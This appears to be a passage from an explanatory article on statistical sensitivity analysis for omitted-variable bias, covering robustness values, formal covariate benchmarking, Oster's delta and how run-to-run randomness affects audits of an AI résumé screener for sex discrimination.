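That is a very weak relationship with sex. For a yes-or-no characteristic that about half of applicants have, a difference of roughly 5 percentage points between men and women would be enough. At the robustness value of 4.9%, the difference would have to exceed 20 percentage points. The 4-point gap therefore survives the extreme scenario only if men and women are almost perfectly balanced on whatever is missing. How seriously to take that scenario depends on how much of the unexplained variation in a machine's decisions one missing input could account for.

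### Why a highly significant gap can be fragile

A t-value of 5 would arise by chance less than once in a million times if there were no gap, but a missing variable could still explain the finding. Cinelli and Hazlett use a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, to estimate whether being injured in an attack on one's village changed attitudes toward peace. The t-value is 4.18, lower than in the hiring example, but the robustness value is 13.9%, almost three times as high. This is because the Darfur regression has only 783 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.15, compared with 0.05 for hiring.

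The next table keeps the t-value at 5 and se × √df at 0.8, and changes only the size of the log.

| Degrees of freedom | Gap | RV | RV at the 5% level | Group-side strength needed in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 points | 39% | 26% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 4.9% | 3.0% | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0025% |

All three gaps are equally significant. But with a million records, the regression can detect a gap of less than half a point, and a very weak confounder can produce a gap that small.

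If the company had a million applications and the gap were still 4 points, the t-value would rise to 50. The robustness value would stay at 4.9%, because √df would grow by the same factor as t. The robustness value at the 5% significance level would rise from 3.0% to 4.7%, because there would be almost no sampling error.

The same caution applies when someone calls a potential confounder "highly significant". In an example from Cinelli and Hazlett, a confounder's relationship with group has a t-value of 200. That confounder explains 99.75% of the leftover variation in group if there are 100 degrees of freedom, but less than 0.5% if there are 10 million.

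### A clean audit needs the same test

Missing variables can hide gaps as well as create them. Suppose the regression had found a coefficient of zero with the same standard error of 0.008, giving a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to +1.6 points. The company might present this as proof that its system treats men and women alike. But a missing variable that explains 4.9% of the remaining variation in both gender and the decision could turn a true gap of −0.040 into an estimate of zero.

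When an estimate is zero, the robustness value that software reports by default is also zero, because it measures how strong a missing variable would have to be to bring the estimate to zero. The auditor should instead choose the smallest gap that would matter and calculate how strong a missing variable would have to be to hide it. For an estimate of zero, f is the size of that gap divided by se × √df. For a gap of 2 points, this is 0.02/0.8 = 0.025, which gives a required strength of 2.5%. If the estimate is not zero, the numerator is the distance between the estimate and that gap. The sensemakr software by Cinelli and colleagues has a setting for confounders that push an estimate away from zero.

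A company that dismisses a 4-point gap because a missing variable with a strength of 4.9% might explain it can't consistently treat an estimate of zero with the same standard error as conclusive, since an equally strong variable could be hiding a 4-point gap. Likewise, an auditor who dismisses the zero estimate for that reason can't consistently treat the 4-point gap as conclusive.

### Several missing variables and the wrong functional form

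The formula has one Z, but a résumé contains many things the log lacks. Cinelli and Hazlett combine these missing variables into a single index by adding them up, each multiplied by the coefficient it would have if the auditor could include them all in the full regression. Omitting the index causes exactly the same bias as omitting all the variables.

The index explains as much of the variation in decisions as the whole set does, because the regression fits the coefficients to predict decisions. It usually explains less of the variation in group than the whole set does, and never more. Entering the strengths of the whole set into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the bias. The 4.9% then refers to everything missing taken together. Showing that no single résumé item reaches 4.9% is not enough, since ten weak items might reach it jointly.

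The set can also include transformed versions of variables the auditor has. Suppose the system gives credit for each year of experience up to ten and none after that, while the auditor's regression assumes that every year counts equally. The part of the true pattern that a straight line misses behaves like another missing variable. So does an interaction the regression omits, such as a test score that counts more for applicants without the certificate. The formula covers these errors, but they use up some of the 4.9%. Unlike the missing résumé text, these errors are ones the auditor can fix by adding curves and interactions to the regression or using a more flexible method.

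### What a linear model of a yes-or-no decision costs

The formula for the robustness value applies to linear regression, which is not an obvious choice for a yes-or-no decision because it can predict chances below 0% or above 100%. Linear regression also summarizes the gap as a single number of percentage points, though the gap may be large among borderline applicants and close to zero among those the system would almost certainly advance or reject. The coefficient is then a weighted average that gives more weight to sets of similar applicants in which both sexes are well represented. It can therefore differ from the direct effect, which is defined as the average over all applicants.

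Many analysts prefer logistic regression for such decisions, but putting its t-value into the formula does not give a robustness value with the same meaning. Cinelli and Hazlett left the extension to nonlinear models for later research. They mention VanderWeele and Ding's E-value as an alternative, which measures in risk ratios how strong a missing variable would have to be. The E-value suits a finding such as "women are 0.9 times as likely to advance". For a difference in percentage points it is only an approximation, whereas the robustness value is exact for a linear regression.

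The standard error is a smaller problem. The formulas use the classical version, which assumes that decisions are equally unpredictable for everyone, but a yes-or-no decision is most unpredictable when the chance of a yes is near 50%. Cinelli and colleagues explain how to use robust standard errors instead, although the significance version of the robustness value then has no simple formula and the software has to search for it. They add that in large samples the choice of standard error matters little compared with the bias.

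Because outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, the formula can also give a bias larger than is possible. In the invented company, 50% of men and 40% of women advanced, and each group makes up half of the applicants. Even if the auditor assumes nothing about the decisions that the system never made, the direct effect must lie between −55 and +45 points. But the formula gives a bias of 80 points for a missing variable that explains all the leftover variation in decisions and half the leftover variation in sex. No such variable could exist with these data. The auditor can cap the result at the limits of −55 and +45 points, but the cap rarely makes a difference for weak confounders.

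### The extension to machine-learning estimates

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to estimates that do not depend on a linear model. The auditor trains one machine-learning model to predict decisions from group and the logged covariates, and another to predict group from the covariates. These models can find curves and interactions that the auditor has not specified. To avoid overfitting, the auditor fits them on one part of the log, applies them to the rest, and then rotates the parts. If the models learn the patterns well, Z no longer has to cover mistakes in how the regression treats the logged covariates, and the whole allowance can cover information missing from the log.

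The bias then has four factors:

bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S

S comes from the log and corresponds to se × √df. C_Y is the square root of the share of leftover variation in decisions that Z explains, whether or not the relationship is linear. If the model still assumes one constant gap, C_D, the group-side term, is the square root of R²/(1 − R²), as before. If the gap can vary freely and the auditor wants its average over all applicants, C_D measures how much more precisely someone could predict a person's group by also knowing Z.

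The new factor, ρ, is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes on the decision side and those it causes on the group side. Its absolute value, |ρ|, is the share of the worst-case bias that actually arises.

A missing variable can help predict both sex and decisions and still cause no bias. Suppose the system favors longer résumés, and women more often submit very short or very long ones, while men's tend to be of medium length, with the same average length for both sexes. Length then helps predict both sex and decisions. But the women with short résumés lose what the women with long ones gain, so leaving out length does not bias the gap, and ρ is zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues call confounding "adversarial" when |ρ| is 1 and "amicable" when it is 0. They suggest that a researcher might assume a value in between for "natural" confounding, such as ρ² = 1/3, which makes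 |ρ| about 0.58.

The main example in *Long Story Short* concerns 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that some U.S. employers offer. People with access to one had $19,559 more in net financial assets than people without. In the paper's current version, adjustment with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, reduces the difference to $9,002 if the effect is assumed to be the same for everyone, and to an average of $7,949 if it can vary. At the 5% significance level, the robustness values are 5.4% and 4.5%, respectively.

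The researchers then consider unrecorded features of the employer, such as how generously it matches its workers' contributions. They assume these features explain 4% of the leftover variation in assets and 3% of the leftover variation in access to a plan. In the constant-effect model, the worst-case bias is $4,196, and the lower end of the confidence interval is $2,497. To check whether the worst case is realistic, they leave out each recorded covariate in turn and calculate its |ρ| from the change in the estimate. No covariate's |ρ| exceeds 1/2. Setting |ρ| to 1/2 for the missing variable raises the lower end to about $4,600.

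In the hiring example, assuming |ρ| = 1/2 instead of 1 would raise the strength needed to erase the gap from 4.9% to 9.5% on each side. The finding would look about twice as robust, even though the auditor had learned nothing new about the résumés. An auditor can't determine ρ from a log that doesn't contain the variable, so an auditor who sets |ρ| below 1 needs to justify that choice and should also report the result for |ρ| = 1.

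## Choosing observed covariates and converting them into a bound

To erase the 4-point gap, a missing variable would have to explain 4.9% of the leftover variation in both sex and decisions. Few people can judge whether something in a résumé could explain that much, so benchmarking compares the missing variable with a logged covariate, such as the certificate. Cinelli and Hazlett show how to turn this comparison into a bound on the bias.

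### The two benchmark multiples

The auditor chooses a benchmark covariate, Xⱼ, from the log. If X₋ⱼ stands for all the other logged covariates, the benchmark multiples are

k_D = R²(D~Z|X₋ⱼ) / R²(D~Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ)

k_Y = R²(Y~Z|X₋ⱼ,D) / R²(Y~Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ,D)

Both k_D and k_Y compare what the missing variable and the benchmark would add to a regression that already contains the other covariates. An auditor who sets k_D to 1 claims that the missing variable would improve a prediction of applicants' sex as much as the certificate does. An auditor who sets k_Y to 1 claims the same about predicting the decision, with sex already in the regression.

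Neither multiple can be calculated from the log, because both numerators contain Z, but the log can rule out some values. For example, if the benchmark alone explained half of the leftover variation in sex, k_D would have to be below 1, since two unrelated variables together cannot explain more than all of that variation.

The certificate, used here as the benchmark, had a partial R-squared of 5% with the decision and 4% with sex in the auditor's first regression. Now that the regression also includes career breaks and the match score, the figures are 4% and 1%. The partial R-squared with sex drops so much because people who have had a career break are much less likely to hold the certificate, so the two covariates capture much of the same difference between men and women.

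### From a multiple to an adjusted estimate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a benchmark covariate, or a group of covariates to treat as one.
2. Find its partial R-squared with group (call it a) and with the decision (call it b), accounting for the other covariates and, for b, also for group.
3. Choose k_D and k_Y.
4. Convert these four numbers into the strengths of the missing variable.
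5. Put the strengths into the bias formula and move the estimate toward zero by the result.

For a single covariate, a reader can carry out step 2 using regression tables, because partial R-squared equals t²/(t² + df). The certificate's t-value is about 20 in the regression that predicts decisions and about 10 in the one that predicts sex. An audit report could easily omit the second regression, and readers need it to check the bound.

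Step 4 uses Cinelli and Hazlett's formal bound:

R²(D~Z|X) = k_D × a / (1 − a)

R²(Y~Z|D,X) ≤ η² × b / (1 − b)

where

η = (√k_Y + r) / √(1 − r²) and r² = k_D × a² / ((1 − k_D × a)(1 − a))

The number r is the size of the correlation that appears between the missing variable and the benchmark when the regression holds group constant, even if the two are unrelated overall. Depending on its sign, this correlation can strengthen or weaken the missing variable's relationship with the decision. The formal bound assumes the worse case, so the second line has "≤". Cinelli and Hazlett show that the bound is tight, meaning that some possible missing variable would reach it.

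For the certificate with both multiples set to 1, the steps are:

- Group side: 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101, or 1.0%.
- Correction: r = 0.0101, so η² = 1.0101² / (1 − 0.0101²) = 1.020.
- Decision side: 1.020 × 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.0425, or 4.3%.
- Maximum bias: 0.8 × √(0.0425 × 0.0101 / 0.9899) = 0.0167.

The coefficient therefore shrinks from −0.040 to −0.023. Adding the missing variable would also change the standard error, so the auditor multiplies it by √((1 − decision-side strength) / (1 − group-side strength)). The next table shows the same calculation for larger multiples and for region, which has a partial R-squared of 0.1% with sex and 0.5% with the decision.

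| Benchmark | Strength with sex | Strength with decision | Maximum bias (points) | Remaining gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, k = 1 | 1.0% | 4.3% | 1.67 | −2.33 | −3.9 to −0.8 |
| Certificate, k = 2 | 2.0% | 8.5% | 3.35 | −0.65 | −2.2 to +0.9 |
| Certificate, k = 3 | 3.0% | 12.8% | 5.05 | +1.05 | −0.4 to +2.5 |
| Region, k = 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.18 | −3.82 | −5.4 to −2.3 |

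A missing variable as strong as the certificate would leave more than half of the gap, and the remainder would still be statistically significant. A variable twice as strong would leave too little to distinguish from zero, and one three times as strong could turn the estimate into a small advantage for women. Omitting the variable could also have made the estimated gap too small. At k = 1, the gap between comparable men and women might be as large as 5.67 points.

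The bias grows almost in proportion to k, so dividing the gap by the bias at k = 1 gives roughly the multiple that would erase the gap. That multiple is 2.4 for the certificate and 22 for region. An auditor could truthfully report either figure for the same gap, but "22 times as strong" sounds far more reassuring.

*Sensitivity Analysis Tools for Regression Models* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, 2024), the manual for sensemakr, describes functions that compute the bound from the data or from published figures. By default, the software sets k_Y equal to k_D. An auditor who can defend a limit on only one of the two should override this default. For example, if the missing variable is as strongly related to sex as the certificate is, but three times as strongly related to the decision, the remaining gap is 1.1 points.

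### Where the benchmark in the Darfur study came from

In the Darfur study of injury and attitudes toward peace, Cinelli and Hazlett use gender as the benchmark. A missing variable as strong as gender would explain about 1% of the leftover variation in who was injured and 12% of the leftover variation in attitudes. It would reduce the estimated effect to 77% of its original size. A variable twice as strong as gender would reduce it to 55%, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 32%, where the estimate would no longer be statistically significant.

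The result holds even in the extreme scenario for a missing variable tied to injury as closely as gender is. Such a variable would explain 1% of the variation in who was injured, but it would need to explain 2.2% to reduce the estimate to zero. The hiring estimate fails the equivalent test. A missing variable that was tied to group membership as closely as the certificate is, and that explained all the remaining variation in decisions, would produce a bias of 8.1 points, twice the gap.

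The choice of gender is based on facts about the attacks. Government aircraft bombed villages crudely, and the militia that followed knew almost nothing about the individuals there. But the militia could see who was a woman, and it targeted women for sexual violence. Within a village, then, gender was plausibly the most important influence on who was harmed. An auditor can't make that kind of argument about k_D, because nobody assigns applicants their sex. The auditor has to justify a particular k_D with evidence about how men's and women's résumés differ.

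### Why informal benchmarking gives the wrong answer

Many researchers used to skip the conversion in step 4. They took the benchmark's raw partial R-squared values, 1% and 4% for the certificate, and calculated how much bias a missing variable with those strengths would cause. Cinelli and Hazlett call this informal benchmarking and show that it can mislead even someone who knows exactly how strong the missing variable is.

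In their simulation, D and Y are continuous and D has no effect on Y. Each is the sum of X, Z and its own random noise, and all these components are independent and have equal variance. The missing variable, Z, is therefore exactly as strong as the logged variable, X, so k = 1 is the correct assumption. A regression that omits Z estimates an effect of 0.5. The informal benchmark reduces this only to 0.31, so a researcher would conclude that a missing variable as strong as X couldn't explain the result. The formal bound reduces it to 0, the true effect.

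Part of the error comes from using the wrong baseline variance. D has three equal sources of variation, so X explains a third of it. Once X is accounted for, Z is one of two remaining sources, so it explains half of what is left. The informal benchmark uses the third where the bias formula requires the half. Dividing by 1 − a corrects this, because (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The same correction on the outcome side raises X's raw figure from 10% to 11.1%. These two corrections alone would bring the estimate down to 0.21.

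The rest comes from holding D constant. Among cases with the same D, those with a high X tend to have a low Z, because both contribute to D (which makes D a collider). A regression that leaves out Z therefore understates the effect of X. X's coefficient drops from 1 to 0.5, and X appears to explain only 10% of the leftover variation in Y, whereas Z would explain 33% if the researcher could add it. The factor η² corrects for this. It equals 3 in this simulation, and 3 × 11.1% is 33%.

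The informal and formal methods give nearly the same maximum bias for the certificate, 1.61 and 1.67 points respectively. The informal method's error grows with the multiple and with how strongly the benchmark is related to group. If a benchmark explained 30% of the leftover variation in sex and 4% of the leftover variation in decisions, the formal method would give more than twice the bias of the informal one. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest revisiting earlier studies that used informal benchmarks, especially those whose benchmark was closely related to the treatment.

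### How much the choice of benchmark matters

The formal bound corrects the arithmetic, but the auditor still has to choose the benchmark, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the match score has a partial R-squared of 19% with the decision and 0% with sex. Suppose also that all six logged covariates together explain 5% of the variation in sex and 39% of the variation in decisions that sex leaves unexplained. The table sets every multiple to 1.

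| Benchmark | With sex | With decision | Maximum bias (points) | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match score | 0% | 19% | 0 | −4.0 |
| Region | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2 | −3.8 |
| Certificate | 1% | 4% | 1.7 | −2.3 |
| Certificate for sex, match score for decision | 1% | 19% | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| All six covariates | 5% | 39% | 15.9 | +11.9 |

Benchmarking on region makes the finding look solid only because region hardly matters. Cinelli and Hazlett call this a moral hazard, warning that "weak covariates can make the apparent bounds look better". An auditor who reports only region has shown that no missing variable as weak as region could explain the gap, which was probably not in dispute.

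The match score is also unsuitable as a benchmark, though less obviously. A benchmark must be related to both group and decision to test anything, and the match score's strength on the group side is zero, as is any multiple of it. An auditor might still think it the toughest available benchmark because it influences the decision more than any other logged covariate.

Cinelli and Hazlett solve this problem by allowing different benchmarks for sex and for the decision. If the certificate is the benchmark for sex and the match score is the benchmark for the decision, the missing variable explains 1.0% of the leftover variation in sex and 0.19 / 0.81 = 23.5% of the leftover variation in decisions. A variable this strong would account for almost the entire gap. This comparison suits someone who believes the résumé text might contain one more thing that is as important as the match score and on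 which men and women differ as much as they do on the certificate.

Comparing a single covariate with everything the log lacks can also make the auditor's estimate look more robust than it is, because many small differences in the résumé text could together matter more than one certificate. Benchmarking on a group of covariates allows for this. The auditor has to compute the group's partial R-squared directly, because the individual values don't sum to it when the covariates are correlated.

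Using all six covariates as the benchmark is the other extreme. It assumes that the variables missing from the log matter as much as those recorded in it, which means the gap could lie anywhere from −19.9 to +11.9 points. Few findings from a log like this would hold under that assumption, but it may still be the honest choice when nobody knows what the system did with the text.

Proxies cause a different problem. If the log recorded membership in a women's engineering society, using that covariate as a benchmark would allow for a missing variable that is nearly a second measure of sex. With 30% on the group side and only 4% on the decision side, the maximum bias would exceed 20 points. A company could choose such a benchmark to dismiss an audit, just as an auditor could choose region to defend one.

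The benchmark also has to suit the quantity the audit is estimating. Career breaks are a sensible benchmark for the direct effect, but a poor one for the unjustified disparity if they are unrelated to how well people do the job. In that case, their strength doesn't indicate how much a missing qualification might differ between men and women.

Cinelli and Hazlett define "as strong as" a given benchmark in three ways. The comparison can use total R-squared, partial R-squared after accounting for the other covariates, or partial R-squared after accounting for both the other covariates and group. The formulas above use the third definition, the only one that the 2024 sensemakr manual lists as implemented. In *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias*, Basu (2023) found that comparisons based on total and partial R-squared can lead to different conclusions, and that total R-squared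 was more cautious in the examples considered.

### Missing variables that overlap with logged ones

All these calculations assume that the missing variable is uncorrelated with the logged covariates, which is rarely true. Someone's supervisory experience is almost certainly related to their years of work. In an earlier paper, *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis when the Confounder is Correlated with Observed Covariates* (2023), Basu proved that without this assumption the benchmark gives a lower limit on the missing variable's strength instead of an upper one, so it can't rule out a stronger missing variable.

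The bound can be far off. Suppose, for example, that the résumé text mentions apprenticeships, which the log does not record. Employers treat an apprenticeship as a substitute for the certificate, so people tend to have one or the other, and the correlation between them is −0.5 after accounting for the other covariates. Both are more common among men, and before accounting for the certificate, the apprenticeship explains exactly as much of the variation in sex as the certificate does. An auditor who knew this would set k_D to 1 and get a group-side strength of 1.0%.

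The true strength is 3.0%. Men who lack the certificate often have an apprenticeship instead, so once the regression holds the certificate constant, the apprenticeship separates men from women much better than it did before. In numbers, the partial correlation is

(0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / √(0.99 × 0.75) = 0.174

and its square is 0.030. If the correlation between the two qualifications were +0.5, the plus sign in the numerator would become a minus and the strength would be only 0.3%. The auditor can't tell which case applies without knowing how the missing variable relates to the logged ones.

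The auditor can restore the bound by defining the missing variable as only the part of it that the logged covariates do not predict. Cinelli and Hazlett mention this approach, and Basu's later paper examines it in detail. Redefining the variable this way does not change the bias, because the regression already accounts for the predictable part. The remainder is uncorrelated with the logged covariates by construction.

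The meaning of k changes. In the apprenticeship example, the correct multiple for the unpredictable part is 3, and the formal bound then gives the right group-side strength of 3.0%. But a recruiter asked to compare apprenticeships with certificates would think about apprenticeships as a whole and answer 1. Basu points out that it is hard to judge a variable nobody has measured, and harder to judge the part of it left over after a regression nobody can run. An auditor should at least ask experts how much men and women with the same certificate status, experience and scores differ on apprenticeships.

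### Oster's method and the tests it fails

Economists more often use a method that Emily Oster published in 2019, which had about 5,600 citations on Google Scholar by January 2026. The researcher must choose two numbers, the R-squared that the decision regression would reach with the missing variables included and δ (delta). δ is meant to measure "proportional selection", or how strongly the missing variables are related to group compared with the logged ones. Researchers usually treat δ = 1 as meaning that the two matter equally, and call a result robust if only a δ above 1 could reduce the estimate to zero.

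Cinelli and Hazlett object that people misinterpret δ, because it depends on how the variables relate to the decision as well as to group. Oster combines the logged covariates into an index, weighting each by its coefficient in the decision regression, and does the same for the missing ones. δ then compares the two indexes' covariances with group, each divided by that index's variance.

Suppose one logged covariate and one missing variable are uncorrelated and on the same standardized scale. The logged covariate has a coefficient of 0.4 in both the decision and group regressions, and the missing variable has a coefficient of 0.2 in both. The logged covariate explains 16% of the variation in group, and the missing variable explains 4%. δ is still exactly 1, because the missing variable's weaker relation with the decision cancels its weaker relation with group. Comparing the variation explained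 directly gives k_D = 1/4. Cinelli and Hazlett cite a study of grammatical gender and women's employment that interpreted a δ of 1.44 as meaning "1.44 times more correlated with treatment".

Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, proposed a general test for such measures. They imagine that the covariates a researcher observes are chosen at random from a list. If half are observed, the observed and unobserved covariates are equally important on average, so a good measure of relative strength should be close to 1 when the list is long. They call this consistency. A good measure should also be below 1 when most of the list is observed and above 1 when most of it is unobserved, which they call monotonicity.

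The version of δ that Oster recommends for correlated covariates fails both tests. Diegert and colleagues prove that it can converge to any number, even when the lottery reveals exactly half of the list. They also ran the lottery on data from a study of U.S. frontier history and Republican voting, which has 22 covariates. For each possible draw, they computed δ and a version of k_D that compares all the hidden covariates with all the visible ones. The table shows how often each measure was at most 1.

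| Covariates visible | k_D at most 1 | δ at most 1 (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 22 | 99.9% | 28.7% |
| 11 of 22 | 51.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 of 22 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

With 19 covariates visible and only three hidden, δ was above 1 in most draws, although it ought to be small. It tended to fall as more covariates were hidden, the opposite of what its users assume. An auditor who reads a statement such as "selection on unobservables would have to be twice as strong" should therefore find out which measure it refers to.

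This evidence supports k_D but covers only part of what an auditor does with it. The proof for k_D requires covariates that are interchangeable and only slightly correlated, and Diegert and colleagues did not analyze k_Y. They also compare all the missing variables with all the logged ones, as in the last row of the benchmark table, so their result does not show that a single covariate picked by the auditor, such as the certificate, is a fair benchmark. They use the lottery as a simple case that any reasonable measure should handle, and do not claim that real data sets arise that way.

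Their own alternative, r_X, also passes both tests and avoids the problem Basu describes. It is based on an imagined regression of group on all the covariates, logged and missing. For each person, the researcher would add up the contributions of the missing covariates and, separately, those of the logged ones. r_X is the standard deviation of the first total divided by that of the second. This definition doesn't require isolating the part of the missing variables that the logged ones don't predict. A companion paper from 2025 turns assumptions about r_X into limits on the bias, including when the logged covariates are correlated with the missing variables (economists call such covariates endogenous controls).

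### The premise and its defense

The benchmark is informative only if the auditor has measured the strongest drivers of the decision or of the differences between groups. Cinelli and Hazlett make this point repeatedly, and they "strongly warn" against using covariates as benchmarks without an argument that they are among the strongest predictors. They want readers and reviewers to insist on that argument before accepting a bound. The calculation can't provide it, because the formulas produce a bound whether the benchmark is weak or strong.

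They defend the method as a way to discipline arguments about missing variables. Without it, a company can dismiss any regression by saying that something might be missing, and an auditor can answer only that the regression includes a lot. The method requires the company to name a factor that could plausibly be 2.4 times as strong as the certificate, or strong enough in some other combination, and the auditor to explain why no such factor exists. Someone who knows the job can then dispute these specific claims.

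For the same reason, Cinelli and Hazlett set no passing threshold for a multiple or for the robustness value. A gap that survives k = 1 may deserve little confidence if the benchmark was arbitrary, but it may deserve a good deal if the auditor knows how the decisions were made and can show that the logged covariates capture nearly everything that distinguishes the groups. They also warn against journals rejecting imperfect studies of important questions because a plausible missing variable could overturn them. An auditor in that position can still report the estimate, explain how fragile it is and identify the records that would settle the question.

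In the hiring example, the premise has already failed once. Before the company found the two stored facts, the auditor was willing to say that nothing in the résumé text was likely to matter more than the certificate. But the match score, which came from that text, explains almost five times as much of the leftover variation in decisions as the certificate does. Controlling for the score left the gap unchanged only because men and women do equally well on it, and the auditor doesn't know whether the same is true of the rest of the text.

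## Why decisions made by an AI system change what the benchmark means

Human recruiters' decisions vary for many reasons unrelated to the applicant, such as the recruiter's mood, so an auditor can hope that little in a résumé matters beyond the logged variables. That hope is harder to defend for an AI system, because its decisions depend on the inputs it receives and, in some systems, on a random element. The auditor can therefore use the bias formula to work out how much the unlogged inputs jointly explain, but only under certain conditions, which the auditor has to check.

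### What the regression leaves unexplained

*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) builds a statistical method on the fact that an algorithm decides using only its inputs and known randomness. The paper studies the effects of algorithmic decisions rather than bias in them. In its main example, the U.S. government used a fixed rule to decide which hospitals qualified for COVID-19 relief money. An ordinary regression implied that each extra $1 million let a hospital take in 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. After adjusting for how the rule treated each hospital's characteristics, Narita and Yata found no increase.

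Their method works because they know the rule and have every input to it, so no missing variable could have influenced which hospitals qualified. The auditor of a résumé screener also studies automated decisions, but has only some of the inputs. Any variation in decisions that the logged covariates and group don't explain must then come from unlogged inputs, randomness, or a regression that misdescribes how the system uses the covariates (the wrong functional form).

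"Inputs" has to include everything that can change the output, including things that aren't about the applicant. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés. All four chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. If a company feeds in résumés in order of arrival, an applicant's place in the queue is an unlogged input, and it could be related to sex.

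A more flexible model can correct the functional form. If such a model, using the same six covariates, raises the R-squared in the invented example from 0.40 to 0.50 and leaves the gap at 4 points, se × √df falls from 0.80 to 0.73, and an omitted variable would have to be slightly stronger to explain the gap away.

### The extreme scenario for a deterministic system

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same inputs. If the invented company's system is deterministic and the auditor has modeled the logged covariates correctly, the unlogged inputs together explain 100% of the leftover variation in decisions. The extreme scenario assumes this same figure. Although it is correct for the unlogged inputs of such a system taken together, Cinelli and Hazlett consider it needlessly conservative in most circumstances and suggest also trying lower values such as 75% and 50%.

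Among applicants alike on sex and the other covariates, the certificate explains 4% of the variation in decisions. The unlogged inputs explain the other 96%, or 24 times as much. The table of benchmarks for this company stopped at three times the certificate. That limit may be generous for one item in a résumé, but it is far too low for the whole text.

In the extreme scenario, an association with sex of 0.25% is enough to erase the gap, which is a quarter of the certificate's 1%. If the unlogged inputs, combined into a single index, were as closely related to sex as the certificate is, the bias could reach the 8.1 points calculated earlier, and the coefficient could lie anywhere from −0.121 to +0.041.

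This comparison may be unfair to the auditor's finding because the index covers everything in the text, including many things on which men and women don't differ, and these dilute its relationship with sex. The logged covariates, which together account for 6 points of the original 10-point gap, provide a closer comparison. An index that combines them, weighted by their influence on decisions, explains about 0.9% of the variation in sex. An index of the unlogged inputs with the same strength would still allow a range from −11.8 to +3.8 points.

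The 100% figure also needs a small correction if the group signal affects decisions, because no other input can fully account for a decision that depends on the applicant's name. For example, if a woman's name turned a yes into a no for 4% of applicants, the unlogged inputs would explain about 94% of the leftover variation. The figure is exact when the signal has no effect, which is the possibility the auditor is trying to rule out.

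The finding of discrimination could still be correct. The measured gap of 4 points may be exactly right, and the same range includes a gap of 12 points, three times the estimate. But the log and the benchmark don't establish discrimination, because the text could easily contain enough information to overturn that conclusion.

### What repeated runs can rule out

Many AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input. Language models choose each word according to probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable word, but the output can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests from many users in batches, and batch size can change how the computer rounds its calculations. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference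 can change which one the model picks.

Chance of this kind is unrelated to the applicant, so it can't bias the gap. It does contribute to the variation that the regression leaves unexplained, and the auditor can subtract it. For each application, let p be the probability that the system says yes given everything it received. Nothing in the résumé can predict how an individual run departs from p, and the variance of those departures is p(1 − p). The most that unlogged inputs can explain is therefore

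cap on R²(Y~Z|D,X) = 1 − (average variance across repeat runs ÷ residual variance)

The residual variance, about 0.16 in the example, is the variance of the decision after accounting for group and the logged covariates. The auditor estimates the average variance by running the system several times on identical inputs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives an unbiased formula for yes-or-no outcomes, developed for tests of AI-written code. With two runs per application, the estimate is half the share of applications on which the runs disagree. If 4% of decisions change between runs, the average variance is 0.02 and the cap is 1 − 0.02/0.16 = 87.5%.

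| Two runs disagree on | Average variance | Cap on decision side | Group-side strength that erases the gap | Range at the certificate's 1% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of applications | 0 | 100% | 0.25% | −12.1 to +4.1 |
| 4% | 0.02 | 87.5% | 0.28% | −11.6 to +3.6 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 37.5% | 0.66% | −8.9 to +0.9 |
| 24% | 0.12 | 25% | 0.99% | −8.0 to 0.0 |

The cap does little to protect the finding unless the system is very erratic. Unlogged inputs as closely related to sex as the certificate could still erase the gap unless chance produces about three quarters or more of the leftover variation.

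Measured rates of disagreement vary widely. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) ran several systems seven times on the same 572 résumés. Laya gave identical results every time, while the shortlist changed by up to 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for GPT-6 Luna. Those two models used coarser scoring scales, which produced more ties at the cutoff. Outside hiring, *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had three AI agents repeatedly judge whether the same financial data showed a predictable pattern. Two runs of the same agent disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the agent. The third row of the table is therefore realistic for some systems, although a résumé screener may behave differently.

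The auditor should count changed decisions and ignore changes in wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini gave different text about a quarter of the time when asked the same thing at temperature zero, but two differently worded answers can recommend the same applicant.

The sample should also reflect the company's actual mix of jobs and applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's repeated ratings of a résumé had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for a finance job and 2.7 for a fraud job. Borderline cases matter most, because an auditor who tested only very strong and very weak résumés would find almost no randomness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev repeatedly judged whether answers met criteria, and every verdict that changed had an average probability within 0.1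 of 50%.

The repeat runs must use the same version of the system that made the logged decisions. A newer and more erratic version would make the cap too low, and the finding would look more robust than it is. The auditor also has to switch off any cache, which would return stored answers and make any system look deterministic.

The log must contain the system's own decisions. If recruiters overrode some recommendations and the log contains only the final result, the repeat runs measure randomness in a different decision from the one logged, and the auditor can't subtract it from the leftover variation. Roy and colleagues recommend recording authorized exceptions separately from the assessment of the applicant's qualifications. They point out that waiving a requirement changes the decision but doesn't show that the applicant meets it.

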